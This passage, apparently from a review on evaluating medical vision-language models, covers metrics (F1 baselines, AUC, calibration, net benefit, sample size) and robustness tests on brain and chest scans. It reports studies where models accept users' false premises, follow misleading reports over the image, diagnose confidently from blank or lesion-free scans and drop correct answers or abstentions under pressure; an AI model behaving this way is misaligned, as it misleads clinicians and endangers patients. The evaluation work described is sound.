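Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the true ones. It should also either assess only statistical performance or explicitly weigh the harms of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither criterion. The *Lancet Digital Health* version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), repeats this finding.

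### What a model can score without any information

A program that labels everyone positive finds every case, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals p, the share of people who have the disorder. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

which comes to 0.57 on FOR2107 and 0.53 on OASIS-3. Vu and Balloccu compare their models with a weaker baseline, a program that labels people positive at random with probability p. Its precision and recall both equal p, so its F1 does too: 0.40 on FOR2107 and 0.36 on OASIS-3. Labelling a larger share of people positive at random always raises the expected F1, and Lipton and colleagues proved that the best strategy for a model with no information is to label everyone positive.

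Some results look better or worse depending on the baseline. On OASIS-3, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave every patient the same answer when the prompt only mentioned a scan, yet its F1 of 0.534 was 17 points above the random baseline.

The higher baseline can also mislead. Given only the FOR2107 record, three of the 12 models scored below 0.40 and another three between 0.40 and 0.57. Those last three were about 74% to 75% accurate, compared with 60% for labelling everyone a control, so their answers clearly contained information. They scored low because they applied the label "depressed" sparingly. GLM-4.1V-9B found only 36% of the depressed people but was right about 96% of those it flagged. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems, because every rule that ignores the patient scores 50% on it.

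Pooling results across several diagnoses can hide the same failure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (2026) tested five models on 6,048 chest X-ray questions. Two models answered "no" to all 864 questions about a collapsed lung, although the correct answer to half of them was "yes". Both fluently described the signs of a collapsed lung in their explanations, then denied that they were present. An evaluation that covers both depression and cognitive decline should therefore score each separately.

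### A higher F1 from the same ranking

Suppose a model gives four depressed patients probabilities of depression of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and six controls 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it labels nobody depressed, and its F1 is zero. If adding a sentence to the prompt raises every probability by 0.20, three of the four patients and none of the controls cross the threshold, and F1 rises to 0.86 even though the ranking of the ten people is unchanged.

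Something similar may have happened when the prompt to Qwen2.5-VL-3B mentioned a scan, since the probability of depression rose in both groups. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, offers a way to check. It separates how well a judge tells two groups apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the standard formulas in a study of when models refuse unsafe requests:

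d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of true cases labelled positive, FA is the share of unaffected people labelled positive, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it gives the positive label more readily.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, d′ is about 1.9 both with the record alone and with the mention, while c falls from 2.3 to 0.6. By this estimate, the mention nearly quintupled F1 without improving the model's ability to separate patients from controls. The record-only estimate is rough because the model had no false positives in that condition, which would make d′ infinite without a correction. The calculation uses the usual one, which adds 0.5 to the counts of true and false positives and 1 to the size of each group.

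Adding the plot and volumes lowers d′ to about 1.5, but that isn't reliable evidence that the extra inputs made the ranking worse, either. The formulas assume that the model's internal evidence varies as much among patients as among controls. If it does, plotting z(H) against z(FA) at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.63, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results with the mention alone and with the plot and volumes would lie on a single line, and the scan data would have changed only the threshold. The record-only result would fall below that line, so the mention might have improved the ranking after all.

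### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC introduced earlier. In the example of ten people, the AUC is 0.96 both before and after the push, because the patient scores higher than the control in 23 of the 24 patient-control pairs each time.

Vu and Balloccu do not report the area under the curve. They could calculate it without running the models again for four models on FOR2107, because they extracted those models' label probabilities with the record alone, with the mention, and with the plot and volumes. If the area stayed the same across the three conditions, the changes in F1 would be due to shifts in threshold. If it rose only when the model received the patient's own scan, that would be the first sign in those data that the scan improves how the model ranks patients.

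An area under the ROC curve (AUC) well below 0.5, the level of chance, means that the model ranks people in the wrong order, which a shift in its readiness to answer cannot cause. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a case outside medicine in which GPT-5.4-mini judged whether people or AI systems had written short German messages, and its confidence ratings gave an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34.

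Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, show that a model can fail at the default threshold even when its scores separate the classes well. They asked the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma whether chest X-rays were normal and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, much as Vu and Balloccu do with their two labels. The model always answered "no", so it recognised none of the normal X-rays, yet its AUC was 0.921. With the threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays but misclassified 30.4% of the abnormal ones as normal.

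On a set of eye photographs, the same model had an AUC of 0.494 for glaucoma. That ranking is no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. Label counts alone cannot show whether a model failed because of a badly placed threshold or poor ranking. For example, the larger MedGemma model in Vu and Balloccu's study identified only 18 of the 487 people in cognitive decline from their records, with no false positives. Either problem, or both, could explain that result.

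Closed models often do not provide token probabilities. An evaluator can ask the model to write out a probability instead, but written probabilities may rank patients less well. On one chest X-ray collection, MedGemma's average AUC was 0.743 with written probabilities and 0.819 with token probabilities.

### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a threshold involves judging how harmful a false positive is compared with a missed case. Labelling everyone with a probability of at least t as positive means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives for each case found. That is up to one at the default threshold of 0.5 and up to four at 0.2. Van Calster and colleagues recommend starting from the medical decision and agreeing on a range of reasonable thresholds with clinicians.

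Wienholt and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This is a convenient way to show that a model ranks cases usefully, but Van Calster and colleagues object that it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

Net benefit puts the harms into the score. For n patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

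If a missed case and a false positive are equally harmful, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's net benefit is 0.21 with the mention alone and 0.14 with the plot and volumes. If a missed case is four times as harmful, the order reverses, with net benefits of 0.238 and 0.285. Labelling everyone depressed would then score 0.245, slightly better than the model with the mention alone. The model's figures use the published labels, which came from a threshold of 0.5. A developer who accepted four false positives to find one more case would lower the threshold to 0.2, and the model with the mention alone might then do as well as it does with the plot and volumes.

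Each version of the prompt needs its own threshold, chosen on the development set, because a change of wording can shift the predicted probabilities for all patients. The development set also needs enough positive cases. Wienholt and colleagues could not set a threshold for fractures because none of the 234 chest X-rays in their development set showed one.

Telling the model how common the disorder is does not replace this step. In Laubrock's experiments on judging authorship, most models trained as assistants shifted their answers more than the stated base rate justified, while models without that training shifted theirs less.

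### Calibration

If a model gives 100 patients an 80% probability of depression, about 80 of them should be depressed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen label, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

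ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what was true:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability of depression and y is 1 for a depressed person and 0 for a control. Lower is better for both measures. Vu and Balloccu used 15 bins of equal width and obtained these results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

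| Inputs | Wrong labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 36.3% | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| Record and scan mention | 18.4% | 0.164 | 0.178 |
| Record, mention, plot and volumes | 25.6% | 0.155 | 0.184 |

About 96% of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) came with the mention, before the model received any scan. The share was 91% for Ministral-3-3B and nearly 80% for InternVL3.5-4B. GLM-4.1V-9B's calibration became slightly worse when it then received the plot and volumes.

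Better calibration was therefore not evidence that the models used the scan. With the record alone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled 3% of people depressed in a cohort where 40% were, so almost any push towards "depressed" would have made its probabilities more accurate. The mention improved calibration mainly because the model made fewer errors; its confidence hardly became more cautious. A model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and the first two rows are close to that pattern.

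The last row shows how ECE can mislead in the other direction. Adding the plot and volumes improved ECE by 0.009, but 128 more people received the wrong label and the Brier score got slightly worse. Cacioli attributes this to ECE mixing a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones with its general tendency to sound confident.

A forecast that gave everyone in FOR2107 a 39.6% probability of depression would have an ECE of zero, because it is right on average, and a Brier score of p(1 − p), or 0.24. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given only the record, did much worse than this forecast. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot, which sets predicted probabilities against observed shares, because ECE depends on the choice of bins and a single number cannot show whether a model over- or underestimates risk. A developer can correct the probabilities afterwards with a simple regression,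 but this leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it adds no diagnostic information.

A model's stated confidence can be even more poorly calibrated. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) asked six models basic questions about brain MRI slices, such as whether a tumour was visible, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.27 to 0.40. Between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, was also the most confident when wrong, with an average stated confidence of 97. The test used single slices, which makes some questions harder, but a well-calibrated model would state lower confidence on harder questions.

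### How many patients a test needs

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disorder, so the size of the whole test set can be misleading. To estimate a sensitivity s to within d either way with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of three points, that is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384. At FOR2107's proportions this means recruiting about 970 people. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disorder, it means about 3,840. Specificity needs its own 384 unaffected people for the same precision, and so does every subgroup for which the evaluator wants an equally firm answer.

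Van Calster and colleagues cite earlier advice to include at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller group. With 100 cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That may be precise enough to reject a poor model but not to choose between two good ones.

A perfect score also needs a confidence interval. If a model produces no false positives among n unaffected people, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. That limit is 0.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the record alone, and it would be 6% for a study with 50 controls.

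Finding out whether the scan improves accuracy can take more patients than measuring accuracy itself. In a paired comparison, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain is roughly

n = 7.84 × share of patients whose result changes between right and wrong / gain²

If the scan raises accuracy by three points and changes 10% of the results, the test needs about 870 patients. If it changes 23%, because it corrects some errors and introduces others, the test needs about 2,000.

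In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of people. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had 4,032 MRI slices from 250 people, about 16 each, and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling people rather than slices. If differences between people accounted for half the variation in correctness, those slices would provide about as much information as 470 independent ones.

Choosing the best of many models also requires separate patients for the final test, as in the four-million-model search for depression. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of brain CT and MRI images, used one part of its data to narrow 20 models to six, then scored those six on a quarter of the data not used in the selection.

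### The minimum to report

| Item | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| Sample | Number of people with and without the disorder, and how many scans or slices each contributed |
| Counts | True and false positives and negatives for every version of the input |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% intervals, with separate results for each disorder, hospital and planned subgroup |
| Ranking | AUC with an interval for every version of the input, and the spread of probabilities in each diagnostic group |
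| Threshold | Its value, the data used to choose it and the number of false positives accepted per case found |
| Trivial baselines | The same scores for labelling everyone positive, labelling everyone negative and giving everyone the average risk |
| Calibration | A calibration plot, the Brier score, and ECE with its bins, stating whether the probabilities came from tokens or written answers |
| Consequences | Net benefit over the agreed range of thresholds, compared with labelling everyone positive and labelling no one positive |
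| Effect of the scan | The paired difference in AUC, sensitivity and specificity, with intervals that resample whole patients |
| F1, if used | The positive label and the F1 of always giving that label |

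## Testing stability, misleading context and missing evidence

Sensitivity, calibration and net benefit are all measured on one fixed version of each case. In a hospital, the same case can reach the model in many versions. One scanner may export its slices from the top of the head down and another from the neck up. A referral letter may name the wrong disease, or the slices that show the tumour may fail to upload. An evaluation should therefore also test whether the model keeps its diagnosis when irrelevant details change or when it is given false statements about the patient, and whether it answers "unsure" when the evidence is missing.

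### Ninety patients with two kinds of tumour

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested stability and abstention on brain scans from 90 patients at four hospitals. Half the patients had a glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread to the brain from a cancer elsewhere. The two can look very similar on a scan, but pathologists had examined tissue from every tumour, so the labels are much more reliable than those in psychiatry.

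Each patient had two MRI scans, usually of about 20 slices each, and the researchers tested the models on each scan separately. One was a contrast scan, taken after an injection that makes the active parts of a tumour bright. The other was a T2 scan, which is sensitive to water and shows the swelling around the tumour. The models received no clinical record. The researchers prompted them to answer glioblastoma, metastasis or "unsure", and to choose "unsure" if the findings were ambiguous or insufficient.

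With "unsure" counted as an error, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro was 80.0% accurate on the contrast scans, GPT-5.4 72.2%, MedGemma-27B 63.6% and Qwen3-VL-32B 60.0%. On the T2 scans, accuracy ranged from 63.3% for Gemini to 45.6% for Qwen. Conventional classifiers, trained on measurements of tumours that experts had outlined, were 71% to 79% accurate, so both kinds of scan contained information that distinguishes the two diseases.

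### Reordering slices and labels

The researchers then presented the same images with the slice order reversed or shuffled, the two diagnoses named in the opposite order in the prompt, or the prompt reworded. The flip rate here is the share of all patients for whom the model's answer changed, including changes to and from "unsure".

| Model and scan | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Labels reversed | Prompt reworded |
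|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, contrast | 11.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, T2 | 21.1% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4, contrast | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 14.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | 7.8% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B, contrast | 23.9% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 19.3% |
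| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 48.9% | 57.8% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

Reversing the T2 slices changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers (interval 7.8% to 22.2%) and, despite MedGemma's medical tuning, 48.9% of its answers (37.8% to 58.9%). Only MedGemma's answer changed for 36 patients, and only GPT-5.4's changed for five, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Naming metastasis before glioblastoma in the prompt changed 67.8% of MedGemma's answers on T2 scans, although the images were identical. The prompt lists both diagnoses in its instructions and again in its answer template. For GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, changing the order only in the instructions altered 14.4% of answers, and changing it only in the template altered 11.1%. A software update that only tidies the template could therefore change patients' diagnoses, so a hospital should repeat these tests after any such update.

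Shuffling the slices is a harsher test than reversing them. Radiologists also follow a structure from one slice to the next, so some loss of accuracy is reasonable when shuffling separates neighbouring slices. Reversal keeps neighbouring slices together and has no clinical meaning.

The models also had to state which side of the brain the lesion was on. Reversing the order of the slices does not mirror any single image, yet GPT-5.4 switched between left and right in 20.5% of the T2 cases where it had placed the lesion on the left, the right or both sides. It switched sides more often than it changed the diagnosis. An evaluation that checks only the diagnosis would miss these switches, which would matter to a surgeon at least as much as a changed diagnosis.

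Similar instability appears outside brain imaging. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* asked models the same chest X-ray question in four formats, including a checklist and a formal consultation request. Agreement between the formats was about 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for MedGemma 1.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of real patient cases that experts graded, includes some where a system's verdict changed between the multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same question.

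### Harmful flips and lucky corrections

A flip can spoil a right diagnosis or correct a wrong one by luck, and the flip rate counts both. Khoramfar and colleagues therefore also report the conditional degradation rate:

conditional degradation = right diagnoses that become wrong or "unsure" / all diagnoses that were right at first

For MedGemma on T2 scans with the labels reversed, this was 24 of 43, or 55.8%. For GPT-5.4 with the slices reversed, it was 3 of 47, or 6.4%. The next table combines these counts with the published breakdown of the flips, so accuracy after each change can be calculated.

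| Model and change, T2 scans | Answers changed | Right diagnoses lost | Right diagnoses gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, slices reversed | 13 | 3 | 10 | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, slices reversed | 19 | 8 | 6 | 63.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, slices shuffled | 25 | 10 | 11 | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| MedGemma-27B, slices reversed | 44 | 17 | 15 | 47.8% | 45.6% |
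| MedGemma-27B, labels reversed | 61 | 24 | 19 | 47.8% | 42.2% |

Accuracy scores show almost none of this instability. Reversing the slices changed MedGemma's answer for 44 of 90 patients, but it got only two fewer right overall. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by nearly eight points, with ten answers becoming right and three becoming wrong. That difference could easily be chance (an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.09), so it is weak grounds for reversing the slices for everyone. None of GPT-5.4's answers changed to "unsure", so a clinician reading them would have had no warning that they could change with slice order.

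A stricter score counts a diagnosis only if it is right in both versions. GPT-5.4 is right both times for 44 of the 90 patients when the slices are reversed. MedGemma is right both times for 19 patients (21%) when the labels are reversed. Two independent coin tosses would both be right 25% of the time. MedGemma's frequent "unsure" answers on T2 scans partly explain its low score.

Evaluators should publish a full table of answers before and after each change. MedGemma's answers flipped for 44 patients under reversal, and the published breakdown labels 45% of these flips, or 20 patients, "correct to wrong". But only 17 correct diagnoses were lost, so the category must also include patients whose answer went from "unsure" to a wrong diagnosis, which is a different kind of harm.

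### Random variation and false reassurance

A model can give different answers to the same input. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading commercial model the same 60 medical exam questions twice with the real images and twice with blank ones. They set its temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token every time. Even so, three answers (5%) differed between the two runs with real images, and five (8%) differed between the two with blank images.

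GPT-5.4's flip rate on contrast scans, 5.6% or five patients, is no larger than this. Khoramfar and colleagues also used a temperature of zero but do not report rerunning identical cases, so their smallest flip rates may be noise. MedGemma's rates are far too high to be explained by noise. A single altered version can also mislead, since three different shuffles of the contrast scans changed 3.3%, 8.8% and 14.4% of Gemini's answers. An evaluator should run the unchanged case and each altered version several times, and report how far the flip rate for each altered version exceeds the rate for the unchanged case.

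Khoramfar and colleagues tested two of the models on 100 patients from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans, to see whether the problem extended to another disease and data set. The models had to distinguish high-grade from low-grade gliomas, with 50 patients in each group.

| Result | GPT-5.4, contrast | GPT-5.4, T2 | Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% |
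| Flip rate, slices reversed | 8.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| Flip rate, labels reversed | 3.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |

The flip rates resemble those in the first cohort. The lowest rate, 3.0%, came from a model that was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on this test. A useful diagnosis must be stable, but a model can also give stable answers by repeating the same mistakes.

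Stability does not prove that a model used the image either. In the experiment by Felizzi and colleagues, the model answered each question with either the real image or a blank one, and the researchers then challenged the answer. When they claimed that three specialists all favoured a particular wrong answer, the model changed 94.4% of its answers based on real images and 98.1% of those based on blank ones. When they only asked it to reconsider, it changed 62.5% of the real-image answers and 51.8% of the blank-image ones, so if anything it kept answers given without evidence more often. A clinician therefore cannot use the model's consistency when challenged to determine whether a diagnosis is based on the scan.

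### False assumptions in the question

Questions often contain assumptions. A doctor who asks a model to describe "the abscess", for example, assumes that there is one. Zhao and colleagues compared how their model, Neuro-VL, and GPT-5.4 respond when such an assumption is false.

The test used 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal, half of them brain MRI and half head CT. For each scan, the model received three kinds of request about one chosen abnormality, such as an abscess or a large haemorrhage. With an abscess, the neutral request was to describe any abscess, the second was to describe the abscess, and the third was to describe the abscess on the left. The model succeeded if its answer did not assert any significant abnormality.

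In a second test, the researchers used 246 MRI scans showing either a glioma or an infarct (tissue that has died from lack of blood). They asked the model to describe the lesion, and the request named either the right disease or the wrong one. The model succeeded if it interpreted the lesion as the correct type.

| Scans and request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
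| Normal scan, abnormality assumed | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, abnormality and location assumed | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Lesion, right disease named | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Lesion, wrong disease named | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 complied with the false request more often when it included a location. In one example, it described an infarct on a scan that showed a glioma. Success also fell when the request placed the lesion in a region where there was none, from 100% to 91.5% for Neuro-VL and to 57.7% for GPT-5.4.

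GPT-5.4's score of 99.6% when the request named the right disease does not measure diagnostic skill, because the request contained the answer. A model that always agreed with the user would score 100% on that row and zero on the next. The results also lack a neutral request for the scans with lesions, which would show how often each model recognised the disease unaided. Evaluators repeating the test should add one, because some of GPT-5.4's errors may come from misreading the scan rather than from the suggestion.

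### Training a model to correct the user

Neuro-VL needed extra training to resist false assumptions in questions. Specialists testing early versions noticed that the model tended to agree when a question assumed a lesion or diagnosis that the scan did not support. Zhao and colleagues therefore added premise-correction examples to the training data. They paired a question written for one patient's radiology report with a randomly chosen scan from another patient, then used the second scan's report to generate an answer that corrected the false assumption and described what that scan showed.

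For example, a question about the size of a left frontal tumour might be paired with a scan showing only an old stroke. Training rewards the model for answering that there is no such tumour and describing the stroke. The wording of the question no longer predicts the answer, so the model has to use the image.

GPT-5.4 accepted the wrong disease in many cases, even though its prompt included an instruction to check whether the images supported anything stated or implied in the question. A developer therefore cannot assume that a warning in the prompt will solve the problem.

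It is unclear how much the premise-correction examples help Neuro-VL reject false claims. Neuro-VL also differs from GPT-5.4 in its design and its vast training on brain scans, and a model that reads scans better should be better at recognizing a false claim. The researchers tested versions of Neuro-VL without some other parts of its training, but do not report testing one without these examples. The false questions in the test also closely resemble those in training, which may inflate the result, as happened with the model that Gurram and colleagues trained on erased lesions.

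A further experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers put the misleading information in a short patient history, followed by a neutral request to review the images. The history described symptoms, reported a finding from an earlier scan, or stated a suspected diagnosis. When it pointed to the wrong disease, Neuro-VL succeeded in 86.6% to 95.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 70.3% to 86.2%, depending on the type of history. Neuro-VL still did better, but by a much smaller margin than with false questions. A language model scored the answers in all of these tests, so evaluators who want to rely on the exact percentages should have clinicians check a sample.

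A model can also be too resistant to suggestions. One that rejected every suggestion would pass a test that contained only false ones, but it would be useless to a doctor who supplied a correct history. Neuro-VL shows little sign of this, since it scored 95.1% when the request named the right disease. Every test that uses false statements also needs matching true ones, for the same patients and in the same style.

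### Reports that contradict the image

A radiology report from the wrong patient, or an old one that software retrieved automatically, carries more authority than a leading question. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye images, replacing the text accompanying an image with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. On the chest X-rays, more than 60% of the answers from two general models went from right to wrong. Calibration also got worse, and for some models the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed.

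The group's follow-up, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, added commercial models and used 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray and text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% |

Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and reads the text correctly 83% of the time. When the text points to the opposite diagnosis, the model will be right only when it misreads the text, or 17% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini scored almost exactly 17%, so they behaved nearly as if the X-ray were not there. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

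However, following the text was sometimes reasonable, because it could include a radiologist's description of the findings and was a better guide than the models' own reading of the X-ray (83% against 67%). The text had a further advantage because software had derived the diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports. A doctor might also trust an expert's report over a weaker reading of the film. But the test does show that the models offer no safeguard when somebody attaches the wrong report, since the image hardly influences the answer.

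The study also reports a negative flip rate, defined as the share of right answers that turn wrong. Gemini's was 66.0%. But if accuracy falls from 83% to 17%, at least 66 of every 83 right answers must have turned wrong, or about 80%. The published figure is consistent with dividing by all patients instead of by those first classified correctly. This is another reason to publish the counts.

Text about other parts of the body reduced accuracy less. The researchers added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray and a wrist ultrasound. With all five, accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5. One of the reports had some relevance, because it described an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite result.

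In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) avoided rewarding models that ignore all context by having a radiologist prepare a reliable and a misleading version of the same document for each of 240 chest X-rays. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and counted how often an answer was right with the X-ray alone but wrong once a document was added.

| Document | Turned wrong, reliable version | Turned wrong, misleading version | Errors that matched the false finding |
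|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |

Even a truthful reason for the scan turned 31.3% of right answers wrong, so only about 14 points of the 45.6% for the misleading reason can come from its misleading content. The difference between the misleading and reliable preliminary notes is about 65 points, though the reliable note practically gave the answer away. The last column provides separate evidence that the misleading content influenced the answers, because a model that was merely confused would seldom choose the one finding out of 12 that the false document suggested.

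The models did very poorly with the X-ray alone, scoring between 8.3% and 35.8%. Guessing among 12 findings would give about 8%, so some of the correct answers were luck, and lucky answers can easily change to wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also gave the models no way to abstain, though "unsure" may be the best answer when an image and a document disagree.

A false-statement test for depression needs a different design, using only statements that something else in the input can refute. If a record falsely states that a patient has no friends, the scan cannot contradict it, so it is not an error for the model to rely on the record. For a patient whose scan shows a normal hippocampus, an evaluator could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the hippocampus is severely shrunken. An evaluator could also add a summary that contradicts the questionnaire below it.

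### Removing the slices that show the tumour

To test abstention, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice on which two neuroradiologists had marked tumour or surrounding swelling. The remaining slices gave no adequate basis for choosing between glioblastoma and metastasis. The table shows the share of "unsure" answers before and after removal.

| Model | Contrast, all slices | Contrast, lesion slices removed | T2, all slices | T2, lesion slices removed |
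|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

All four models abstained more often when the lesion was absent, but on the contrast scans Gemini still named a tumour type for 58.9% of patients and MedGemma for 76.1%. Gemini was the most accurate model on complete contrast scans, so accuracy on complete cases is a poor guide to how a model behaves when evidence is missing.

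The remaining slices might still have contained clues, such as tissue pushed aside by a nearby tumour. The researchers therefore gave 30 of the reduced scans to a neuroradiologist who did not know the diagnoses or how many slices were missing. The sample had equal numbers of each disease and each kind of scan. The neuroradiologist answered "unsure" and judged the evidence insufficient for all 30. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reduced scans with insufficient evidence has a lower limit of 88.4%, so a few of the others may have been diagnosable, but far too few to justify Gemini's and MedGemma's results.

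Another possibility is that the models had learned to avoid answering "unsure" even when that was the right answer. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 more explicit guidance to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. With the lesion slices removed, abstention rose from 73.3% to 80.0% on the contrast scans and from 90.0% to 97.8% on T2, but the model still gave one in five patients a diagnosis from the reduced contrast scans. Abstention hardly changed on complete scans, so the guidance did not simply make the model abstain more often regardless of the evidence.

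Both columns for each scan are necessary, because a model that always answered "unsure" would pass the removal test perfectly. Qwen scored 98.9% on the removal test for T2, but it also abstained for 28.9% of patients when the tumour was visible. Counting "unsure" as an error can also understate how accurate a model's diagnoses are. MedGemma's accuracy on T2 was 47.8%, but it was right for 43 of the 59 patients it diagnosed, or 73%. Evaluators should report both the share of patients who receive a diagnosis and the accuracy among them.

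### How to offer "unsure"

The wording of the option to abstain can affect how often a model chooses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on photographs taken in simulated fog and murky water. In thick fog, one Qwen model abstained on 85% of questions when the option read that the image was too unclear to decide, but on 53% when it read only "I don't know". The wording made no difference for two other models. Another model chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of clear images, so it would have appeared cautious in a test that used only foggy ones. Brain scans may give different results, but trying two wordings on the development set takes little work.

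A model that abstains should also keep abstaining when a user challenges it. In the experiment by Felizzi and colleagues, the prompt allowed the model to abstain if the image was missing or unreadable. With blank images, the model mentioned the problem for 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of those. It abstained on only four questions in one run and six in the other, and it abandoned every one of those abstentions when the researchers challenged it. In one of the runs, the challenge was only a request to reconsider the answer carefully, which a busy doctor could easily type.

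Asking again did not improve the diagnoses either. Of the model's initially correct answers, 100 had changed after ten rounds of pressure, and 99 of those were wrong. A model that seldom invents findings may still yield to pressure. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) compared six medical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that those least prone to invention yielded most readily. If clinicians will be able to converse with the product, the abstention test should include at least one follow-up message.

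If a scan is missing but the clinical record supports a diagnosis on its own, the system should say that no scan was available and give the probability that the record justifies, rather than answer "unsure". For depression, removing the record and leaving the scan is the more revealing test. The best conventional models reached only 62% balanced accuracy from brain data, so a confident diagnosis of depression from a scan alone goes beyond the evidence. Vu and Balloccu's prompt permitted only two labels, so their experiment could not show whether any model would have abstained.

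### Setting acceptable limits

Khoramfar and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should not change solely because the slices or labels are reordered. That is the right aim, but a limit of zero changes would fail any model whose answers vary between identical runs. It would also be impossible to verify, since even testing 300 patients without a change would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

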